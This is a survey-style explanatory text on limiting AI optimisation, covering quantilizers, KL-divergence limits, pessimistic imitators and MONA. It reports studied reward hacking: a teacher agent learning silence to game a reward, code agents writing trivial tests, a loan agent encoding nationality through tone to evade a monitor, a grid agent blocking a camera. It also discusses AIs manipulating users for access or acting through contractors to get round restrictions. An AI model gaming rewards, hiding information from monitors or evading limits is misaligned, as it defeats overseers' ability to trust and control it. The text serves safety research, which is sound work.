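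As with the earlier limit on the average squared error, the best guarantee comes from weighting candidates in proportion to how far their scores exceed a cut-off. Selection should be strengthened only until the extra predicted gain no longer covers the extra possible error. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, the rule is not to select. Bakshi and Bose estimated the spread of the errors from 100 pairs of candidate movements, ranked by their true return, and found this rule the safest of the methods they tried. It kept between 86% and 94% of the copying controller's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so the robot avoided severe failure but did slightly worse than with no search. In a real application, a person would rank the pairs, and the rule could not detect a bias that this person shared with the score.

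In a related approach, the designer keeps a range of possible value functions instead of a single score, and uses plans held back from training to bound the estimates' average error on human-like plans. Selection can multiply that error by at most the amplification factor, so the system considers every value function within this limit and chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case value.

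Suppose the hospital improves its forecasts until they miss the true benefit of managers' plans by 0.1 weeks on average, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of one week. In the simplest version of the rule, it is best to sample from about the top 18% of plans, which guarantees a benefit of 0.9 weeks. If the average error falls to 0.01 weeks, the system can sample from the top 3% and guarantee 1.9 weeks. When some estimates are much less certain than others, the rule may also exclude the highest-scoring plans and concentrate on slightly lower-scoring ones that the designer understands better.

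The bound is useful only if it is tight and comes from the same kinds of plans that the system will draw. It gives no information about plans that never appear in the base distribution. A designer with only a loose bound must accept a weak search and may be tempted to switch off the limit whenever a task looks safe.

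## Where the human-like distribution comes from and how it fails

A quantilizer limits hidden harm relative to its base distribution, which ideally matches what careful hospital managers would propose. Nobody can write that distribution down, and MIRI acknowledges that the design depends strongly on how the designer specifies it. If the designer uses an approximation, the limit is relative to that approximation rather than to what the managers would actually propose.

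### Recorded plans, imitators and language models

The most direct source is a file of plans that people have written. Every plan sampled from the file is one that a person proposed. But old plans refer to old wards, staff and budgets, and files are small. In a file of 1,000 plans, the top 0.1% is a single plan, so a random draw from it always gives the same plan.

The file will also include plans by careless or dishonest authors. Suppose 2% of the plans contain a careless mistake unrelated to the score, and another 1% come from managers who wrote them to make the figures look good. If all the plans in the 1% score in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer returns one of them 10% of the time, while the rate of careless mistakes stays at about 2%. Removing the dishonest plans would require recognising them, which is hard when their flaws are hidden.

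A designer who needs plans for new circumstances can train a model to imitate people's recorded choices. The standard method, *behavior cloning*, adjusts the model to make those choices as probable as possible. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that this training covers the situations that people reached, but not others that the imitator's own actions lead to. If a robot grasps a cup slightly off-centre, its camera may show something that was in no demonstration, and its next movement is a guess. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a result that such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. An imitator that gets one step in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations could therefore make up to 0.4 errors on average in a 20-step plan, compared with 0.02 if errors did not compound.

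An imitator can also be too accurate. A nearly perfect model of one manager on one day would predict a single plan with near certainty, leaving no alternatives to select from. The designer would then have to add variety, for instance by modelling many managers or slightly changing the circumstances.

The easiest source of a human-like distribution today is a language model trained to predict human text that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A finished chatbot is a worse choice because its training has already selected for some score by an unknown amount. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting the model with the words of a good person about to explain how they will do the task. The model might instead write as someone who wrongly thinks they are good. Asking for an exceptionally capable person, or selecting harder among the answers, makes the output less typical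 of ordinary people. At the extreme, the model might write as a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, adds that the training text contains a lot of fiction, which skews the model's predictions of how people act.

Recent training text also contains many AI-written plans. Suppose a flaw occurs in one of every 10,000 plans by people, but ten times as often in AI-written plans, because the AI had already selected them for their scores. If a fifth of the plans in the training text are AI-written, the flaw's base rate rises to 2.8 in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer could return a flawed plan up to 28 times in 10,000, instead of ten. A designer could train only on older text, but the model would know nothing about recent treatments and rules.

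### Plans that are harmless only from a person

Even a perfect copy of human planning can be unsafe if the copy's actions have different effects. In the earlier example, 39% of managers propose sending patients to hospitals with shorter queues, and a 0.1-quantilizer proposes it 90% of the time. If 100 hospitals use the same system, about 90 of them will send patients away, compared with 39 if managers decided, and many will pick the same few destinations, where queues will soon be long. A reader who looked at any one of the 90 plans by itself would not find a flaw in it.

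Speed matters too. A manager who phoned patients to ask whether they still need surgery would notice within the first 20 calls that some had misunderstood the question. A system could send the same question to 50,000 people overnight and take everyone who doesn't reply off the waiting list.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's strongest results on imitation require a *fair* environment, in which an action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator chose it. They remark that it is unclear what imitation achieves without fairness. A designer could try to restore fairness by asking what people would do if they made one decision for 100 hospitals at once, but few people have made such a decision, so there is little to imitate.

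### Why an imitator leaves room for inhuman plans

Situations without precedent cause a further problem, even if everyone in the training data was careful and honest. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that an optimiser can use an imitator's uncertainty to get around a limit on KL divergence. Their imitator is Bayesian, which means that it considers many hypotheses about how people behave and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. The argument has four steps:

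1. In a new situation, the imitator doesn't know what people would do, so it has to give some probability to things that no person would do.
2. An optimiser can make those things much more likely, at a limited cost in KL divergence.
3. Strategies that nearly maximise a score are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator gives simple behavior more probability than complicated behavior, so simple strategies are the cheapest to adopt.

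The second step depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose managers would never delete the whole waiting list, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.1%. The divergence from the managers to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training measure. The divergence from the imitator to the managers is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does what they never do. If an optimiser deletes the list every time, the designer who measures the divergence from the optimiser to the imitator gets only $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats.

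Better training can't always close this gap. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that for any number of demonstrations, there are tasks with unseen questions on which no method can guarantee a finite divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator.

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper shows how little divergence an optimiser needs. Let $K$ stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that does a job, $\hat P$ for the imitator and $h$ for everything that has happened so far. Suppose an event of type $E$ happens for the first time. Then for any target $v$ below the highest achievable expected score, some strategy $Q$ scores more than $v$ on average, with

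$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) < K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\hat P(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits.}$$

$K(U)$ is the length of a program that computes the score, and $K(E)$ is the length of one that recognises the event. The third term is the length of a program that computes the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. This product determines when the strategy's search can stop. The small constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself. The bound does not depend on how the people behaved or how long the strategy continues.

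The proof pairs every hypothesis about the managers with a twin. Suppose the event is the waiting list passing 50,000 names for the first time. The twin makes the same predictions as the original hypothesis until that day, and then predicts that the managers will do whatever shortens the list most. This is implausible for real managers, but the records can't be used to rule it out, because the list has never been that long. If the extra instructions that define the twin take 30 bits, the imitator must still give the twins about a billionth of its total belief. An optimiser can therefore act as the twins predict for a one-time penalty of 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

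The same argument applies to a cap on the amplification factor, but only if the cap is loose. Thirty bits correspond to a factor of about a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans would raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behavior to at most one in 100 million, but one that chooses in ten separate stages could reach an amplification factor of ten billion.

Collecting more data barely helps. The amount of training affects the bound only because simple events gradually stop being new, and the new ones that remain take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation distance, the largest change in the probability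 of any set of outcomes, doesn't help either. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the score, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of people.

The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours short programs. No real computer can run this imitator exactly. The theorem shows only that a high-scoring strategy fits within the budget, not that training would find it. It is a separate assumption that such a strategy would be dangerous, although the earlier evidence on overoptimization makes this plausible.

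Real neural networks may fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to copy experts in simulated robot tasks. The networks' uncertainty shrank almost to zero far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown. A KL penalty then pulled the robot towards bad guesses, and learning became slow and unstable. Replacing the networks with a statistical model that grows less certain in unfamiliar situations fixed this and greatly improved performance. But a less certain imitator also gives an optimiser more freedom there, so the same change could worsen the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe.

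### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time but is far behind current ones. In a simulated conversation, the original Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and an agent built on Mixtral learned to write a teacher's. A small language model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

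The usual fixed penalty per token did not work well. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore strictly limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

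With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all 10 trying to establish silence and partly succeeded.

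The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Which it judged better | Which it judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral and 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% of the time | Mixtral, 71% |
| Original Mixtral and 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

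A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model would produce it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues guess, without having measured it, that fewer than one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral itself.

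Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in its first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent more often, although the allowance per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. A limit of 0.08 nats per token sounds strict, but it allows about 20 nats over 256 tokens and about 200 nats over 2,560 tokens, enough for ten such changes of behavior.

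The experiment supports the claims that an imitator allows simple, inhuman behavior and that an optimizer will find it. The silent teacher wasn't dangerous, though, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that high-scoring strategies are simple because they score highly, since silence is simple for other reasons.

*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* offers a similar intuition that, in longer texts, a KL penalty keeps individual sentences natural but may hardly affect the plan they describe. A hospital plan could use all of its allowed divergence on one sentence about removing patients who don't reply within a week, and the rest could be ordinary management prose. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suspects that such a strange text would also have a strange summary. A designer might then catch it by comparing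 summaries, though the commenter says this would need testing.

### An imitator that asks for help

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from the earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Their *pessimistic imitator* considers every hypothesis about people that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h).$$

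The set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains each hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all hypotheses with equal or greater weight, including itself. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person with the remaining probability.

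Suppose that under one hypothesis managers choose extra sessions 60% of the time, transfers 39% and a purge 1%, while under another the figures are 50%, 50% and 0%. The imitator chooses sessions 50% of the time and transfers 39%, never chooses the purge, and asks a manager the other 11% of the time. In an unfamiliar epidemic, the figures might be 90%, 10% and 0% under the first hypothesis and 10%, 80% and 10% under the second. The imitator would then ask 80% of the time.

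If the true description of the managers is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the managers do. A system within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the managers. The same holds for the amplification factor, so if the system makes a plan at most ten times as likely as the imitator does, it also makes that plan at most ten times as likely as the managers do. The probability that the true description stays in the set forever is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99%.

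The price is the number of questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must query less and less often. But with the values above and ten possible actions, the limit is about $2.4 \times 10^{32}$, so the theorem would still allow it to query on every decision for as long as any hospital exists.

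The imitator did much better in a small simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. With about half a million hypotheses, it asked for help at about 487 of 32,768 steps on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Nobody knows how to build such an imitator on the scale of a language model. It would have to keep track of every plausible hypothesis about the people who wrote its training text, and the true hypothesis would have to be among them. A language model gives only one set of probabilities. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on similar text may share a mistake, and comparing them wouldn't reveal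 it.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) later developed parts of this idea in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several models on separate parts of a set of human preferences and combine them through a worst-case rule that favours agreement. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution that produced the data, but its guarantee against over-optimization covers only problems small enough for a table to list every case.

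Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several existing models, some of which may be malicious. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models give it. With three models, of which the designer assumes that at least two are safe, it accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the two lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all three}}.$$

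If three models give a candidate answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, the method accepts it 94% of the time, but only 0.3% of the time if they are 0.10, 0.0001 and 0.0001. If the method has accepted nothing after $R$ tries, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the two safest models, even if the designer doesn't know which two those are.

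Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would rarely answer. Long plans make this problem worse, including for the pessimistic imitator. Even if its hypotheses agree so closely that the lowest probabilities they assign to each possible next word always add up to 0.99, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-word plan without asking for help.

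*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and if knowledge carries over between similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such conditions, a learner can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The improvement can be very slow. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the time-dependent part of the paper's bound falls by only about half over a million decisions.

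*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator that is allowed to stop when its demonstrations are uninformative, because an imitator that has to act anyway can do arbitrarily badly. Stopping is a reasonable choice for a system that only proposes plans, since a manager can still write the plan.

### Training a quantilizer

One of the two philosophers behind Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Commenters on *Explained Simply* are more optimistic. They suggest sampling answers from a trusted language model and keeping only the top-scoring tenth. Anyone with a model and a way to score its answers can do this now. But the method doesn't train a quantilizer, and it assumes a trustworthy model, which is the hardest part to get.

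It would be more convenient to train a model so that its first answer already comes from the right distribution. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests rewarding the model for a high score and penalising its Rényi divergence from an imitator. Rényi divergence is a family of measures, and the most extreme is the logarithm of the amplification factor. Training with that measure would ideally produce roughly a quantilizer. A developer can estimate an average such as KL divergence from a sample of answers, but the amplification factor is harder to estimate because it depends on the single worst answer, which the sample will probably miss.

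A developer could also sample with a quantilizer and train a second model to copy the chosen answers. The copy would make its own errors in unfamiliar situations. If the developer repeats this, using each copy as the next base distribution, the amplification factors multiply, as they do for plans built in stages.

Even successful training would not help with a task the AI can do only in its own way. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by the methods people use, so it usually fails when it imitates a person filling in the grid. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will solve at most one puzzle in 10,000, although the AI could solve all of them without the limit.

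## Restricting how far ahead and how widely a plan may reach

For some tasks, nobody has a human-like distribution of plans worth sampling from. A designer can instead restrict how far ahead a plan reaches, how long it runs or what it may use. These restrictions don't require estimating how likely a person would be to propose the plan.

### Four limits

Besides limits on scope, there are at least three different restrictions that people call a "short horizon":

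- *Lookahead* is how many future steps the planner considers when it chooses the next one.
- The *training horizon* is the period over which training gives an action credit for later rewards.
- *Running time* is how long a plan may continue before it ends or needs a person's approval again.

A system can be short-sighted in one of these ways but not in another. A chess program trained on the results of whole games can play well without looking ahead, because it has learned which positions tend to win. A language model trained on one reply at a time can still write a five-year plan if someone asks.

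Suppose the hospital's planner chooses one action a month and is scored on how many weeks it cuts from the average wait. Saturday sessions cut 0.5 weeks every month. The planner could also add a question to the referral form that most doctors will leave blank. The extra paperwork adds 0.1 weeks to the wait in the first month, but in the second month the hospital can remove every incomplete referral, which cuts 5 weeks. A planner that looks one month ahead chooses the Saturday sessions. One that looks two months ahead chooses the form, because it cuts 4.9 weeks in total and the Saturday sessions cut only 1.0.

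Giving later gains less weight would not reliably prevent this. The planner would still choose the form even if it valued next month's gains at only 14% of this month's. A strict limit on how far ahead it looks does prevent it, unless the first step happens to score well on its own. If the longer form discourages some referrals and shortens the wait by 0.6 weeks in its first month, a planner that looks only one month ahead adopts it, and a month later its best single action is to remove the incomplete referrals.

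| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short lookahead | Set-ups that pay off only after the cut-off | Harm done in one step, and long-term habits learned in training |
| Short training horizon | Learning to prepare later gains or gather resources for them | Harm done in one step, and long-term aims from other training |
| Short running time | Slow accumulation of money, access or influence | Lasting effects of quick actions, such as deleted records |
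| Narrow scope | Harm that needs a forbidden action or resource | Harm done by permitted actions or through other people and systems |

### Training one step at a time

The most developed proposal for a short training horizon is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed at Google DeepMind to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The referral form and the later removals are an example.

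Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ that maximises the expected value of

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum is what teaches the system to prepare the ground for later steps. MONA removes it and maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).$$

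Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. Training works as follows:

1. The system takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to, and scores it.
3. Training reinforces the action according to these two numbers only.

At the hospital, a manager would approve the new question only if the answers seemed worth collecting. The 5 weeks gained from the removals would never count towards the first step, so training would not teach the planner to set them up. This works even if the manager does not notice the scheme. MONA differs from the usual remedy for reward hacking, in which developers spot bad behavior and change the reward to discourage it.

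Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has an incentive to influence its immediate situation, reward, and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The method can also do better than imitation. Suppose approval for an action is the reward that a competent person would collect if they took over afterwards. The trained system then earns at least as much reward as that person in every situation, because it improves on one of the person's decisions at a time. If approval instead reflects the best possible way to continue, the system learns the best possible policy. Both results assume perfect training and measure success by the reward, which may contain errors.

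### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model to program badly at first, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward than the ordinary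 agent but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

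The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more and almost never triggered the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same figures, it stressed how little disposable income she had. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

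In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still used tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So removing the monitor would not have made the agent's reasoning honest.

The third environment was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a reward, but a camera ends the task when it sees the first one go in. An agent can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures for neural-network agents from the original researchers' released data:

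| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also retrained an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, so MONA's success did not depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

The researchers also varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised in the grid. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating. The agent could safely use a longer horizon when blocking the camera took more boxes, but the designer of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest harmful set-up takes.

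A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never colluded consistently, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. The successful results in the other three environments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed those environments to encourage multi-step cheating, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

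### Where the foresight comes from

MONA depends on a person predicting results to give approval, rather than measuring them. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, and used the reward from the copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and decisions depended on nationality again, even though training still covered one step at a time.

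Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks, assuming the AI continues the task. Delegating the prediction to a research team or a prediction market allows more ambitious plans, but traders in a market might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the method was improper. At the other end of the ranking, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

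This is a serious problem for the hospital, because one of its proxy scores is the predicted length of the waiting list a year from now. An accurate forecast would include the later removals, so the new referral form would score well in its first month. A planner that uses a one-year forecast to choose one month's action is still optimizing for results a year away.

Heath tried replacing the ideal approval in the camera environment with a learned one. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to be part of the cheat, and the difference between the two served as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, mostly one per setting, with at most about 3,000 training steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that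 fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

Even when the overseer's approval is good, MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and it is unclear how small that is for a very capable system. A system may also have long-term aims from other training, or come across the first half of a harmful strategy because that half was rewarding for another reason.

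The method can also discourage good plans that people don't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, rather than for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

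### What a short-sighted planner misses

Many good plans begin with steps that achieve nothing by themselves. To open a new operating theatre, the hospital may have to raise money, recruit staff and train them before it treats any extra patients. A planner that looks only three steps ahead counts the expense and effort of these steps but not the benefit that follows, so it keeps choosing Saturday sessions.

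Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, proved a general version of this for systems that choose scientific experiments. Their planners can immediately take measurements that use few resources but reveal little, or build a chain of tools that leads to a decisive measurement. Building a tool reveals nothing about the question, so a planner that counts only the information it can get within its lookahead chooses the less informative measurements whenever the decisive one lies beyond it. For any fixed lookahead, there is a problem whose chain is one step too long, and there is no limit to how many times more resources the planner can use than the best possible plan.

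In a simulated test, a planner with a lookahead of $H$ steps reached the answer only if the chain of tools was shorter than $H$. With a lookahead of three, it handled chains of one or two tools but failed with three, because the final measurement also counts as a step. At each setting, all five trials gave the same result. In another test, with a two-tool chain, a planner that maximised immediate information failed in all 100 simulated worlds. A planner that took account of the missing tools succeeded in all 100, at less than a third of the allowed cost.

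Hassoon and Dredze constructed these problems to show the effect and do not claim that real research often has this structure. When cheap measurements were informative enough, the short-sighted planner did well and sometimes spent less. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. With 11 possible actions, an exhaustive search examined 135 possibilities at two steps and 18,661 at four.

Their successful planner used a map of which tools depend on which others to estimate the remaining cost of reaching the answer, rather than searching further ahead. In MONA, the overseer's approval can serve the same purpose. A manager who knows why the hospital needs more anaesthetists can approve of recruiting them long before the new theatre opens. But this only helps with preparations whose purpose the manager understands. The lookahead limit itself applies equally to recruiting anaesthetists and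 to adding the trick question to the referral form, since both take effort now and bring benefits later.

Language-model agents can be short-sighted without anyone intending it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions they could answer by following links through a network of facts. Some first steps were traps that looked best but led away from the answer. Agents that scored one step at a time often fell into them and rarely recovered. Keeping several candidate paths open helped only a little, because the agents still ranked the paths by how good each step looked. Simulating a few steps ahead helped much more. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. A small open model with lookahead often beat GPT-4o reasoning step by step, though both are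 old models now.

On other tasks, the horizon makes little difference to accuracy. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose one database query or search at a time with agents that wrote out every step first and replanned only if one failed. Across about 3,000 questions and four language models, it found no evidence that either method was more accurate, but planning everything first used a third to a half as much text. Horizon here means how much of the plan the agent writes before acting, not how far ahead it evaluates consequences. The questions were well defined, and choosing one step at a time may still be better for exploratory work.

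A plan written out in full also helps the person who has to approve it. The manager can read the new referral question and the removal rule together before either takes effect. If the AI proposes one step at a time, the manager sees the question in March and the rule in April, and may not connect them.

### Restricting actions and resources

A limit on scope doesn't depend on how the planner thinks. If the hospital's system has no permission to change patient records, it cannot delete them, however far ahead it plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a narrower range of actions and a shorter planning horizon among the ways to make AI agents safer. The paper describes agency as a combination of *affordances* (the ability to act in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. According to the paper, a system needs all three to escape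 human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control risks.

Each of the three is a matter of degree, however, and a useful planner needs some of each. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends considering every action that an affordance could enable, then using permissions to limit the affordance as far as possible. A system that needs to read the waiting list, for instance, may not need to edit it. The playbook also warns that an advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it further access. Whoever grants permissions should therefore not rely on the system's explanation of why it needs them.

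Permissions work best where engineers know which actions are dangerous. An AI that manages a data centre can act freely within a safe range of settings. Such a boundary is much harder to draw for an agent that uses a computer, because the agent can usually reach the same result in many ways. A developer might forbid the agent to delete a file, but the agent could still overwrite the contents with blanks.

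*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that an agent can also get around a restriction by acting through other agents. The hospital's planner may have no power to remove patients itself, but it could propose paying a contractor for each name removed. A scope limit therefore has to cover what the plan causes others to do. No permission system can enforce that part, so someone has to read the plan to catch such proposals.

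A restricted planner can also do harm within its permitted scope. For example, one that can only book operating theatres could fill them with quick, minor operations, which would shorten the waiting list but make patients with cancer wait longer.

Under Jessica Taylor's idea of *targeted impact*, the planner gets credit only for effects that come about through an intended route. The hospital could forecast the waiting list with and without the plan's operations, holding the number of removals fixed. A plan with 300 operations and 2,000 removals would get credit for 300. Removing names would earn nothing, though the planner could still propose it for another reason, such as saving staff time. The forecast needs a reliable model of which causes produce which effects. The planner could also still favour minor operations, since they count as treatment.

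### Chaining short plans into a long one

Suppose the manager asks every Monday for a one-week plan. Each plan starts where the last one stopped, so after a year the hospital has carried out a 52-week plan that nobody ever read as a whole, despite the limit on how long a plan may run.

The training horizon stays short if the manager judges each plan by what it seems likely to achieve. The generator then has no reason to prepare in March for a result in June. Harmful combinations like the five removal rules can still arise by accident, and if the generator is a quantilizer, its weekly amplification factors multiply together.

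The protection disappears if the manager selects by results. Suppose the hospital tries ten versions of the generator for a year and keeps the one that shortened the list most. A version that happened to add the referral question early and remove incomplete forms later would probably be the one kept. Each plan would still last only a week, but the hospital would have optimised over a year. Training a new generator on the most successful sequences of weekly plans would have the same effect.

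Limited lookahead can fail more simply if the manager asks for the first week of the best possible five-year plan, because the system has to think about all five years to answer well. Bengio and colleagues see this risk in their own proposal, Scientist AI, a system that has no goals and only estimates how probable different answers are. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and connect it to software that carries out the answers. The combination would be an agent, even though Scientist AI alone is not. They suggest using another copy of the system to estimate the risk of each question and answer, and to block those above a set threshold. This check would catch a single dangerous request more easily than a long series of requests that each look harmless.

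Scope limits work best when plans are chained, provided that they apply to the whole series. A limit of 200 removals per plan allows 10,400 a year if the manager approves a new plan every week, while a yearly limit of 200 keeps the total at 200 however many plans are approved. Fixed permissions also restrict the fiftieth plan as much as the first, whereas a manager who has approved 49 plans without trouble may read the next one less carefully.

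### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

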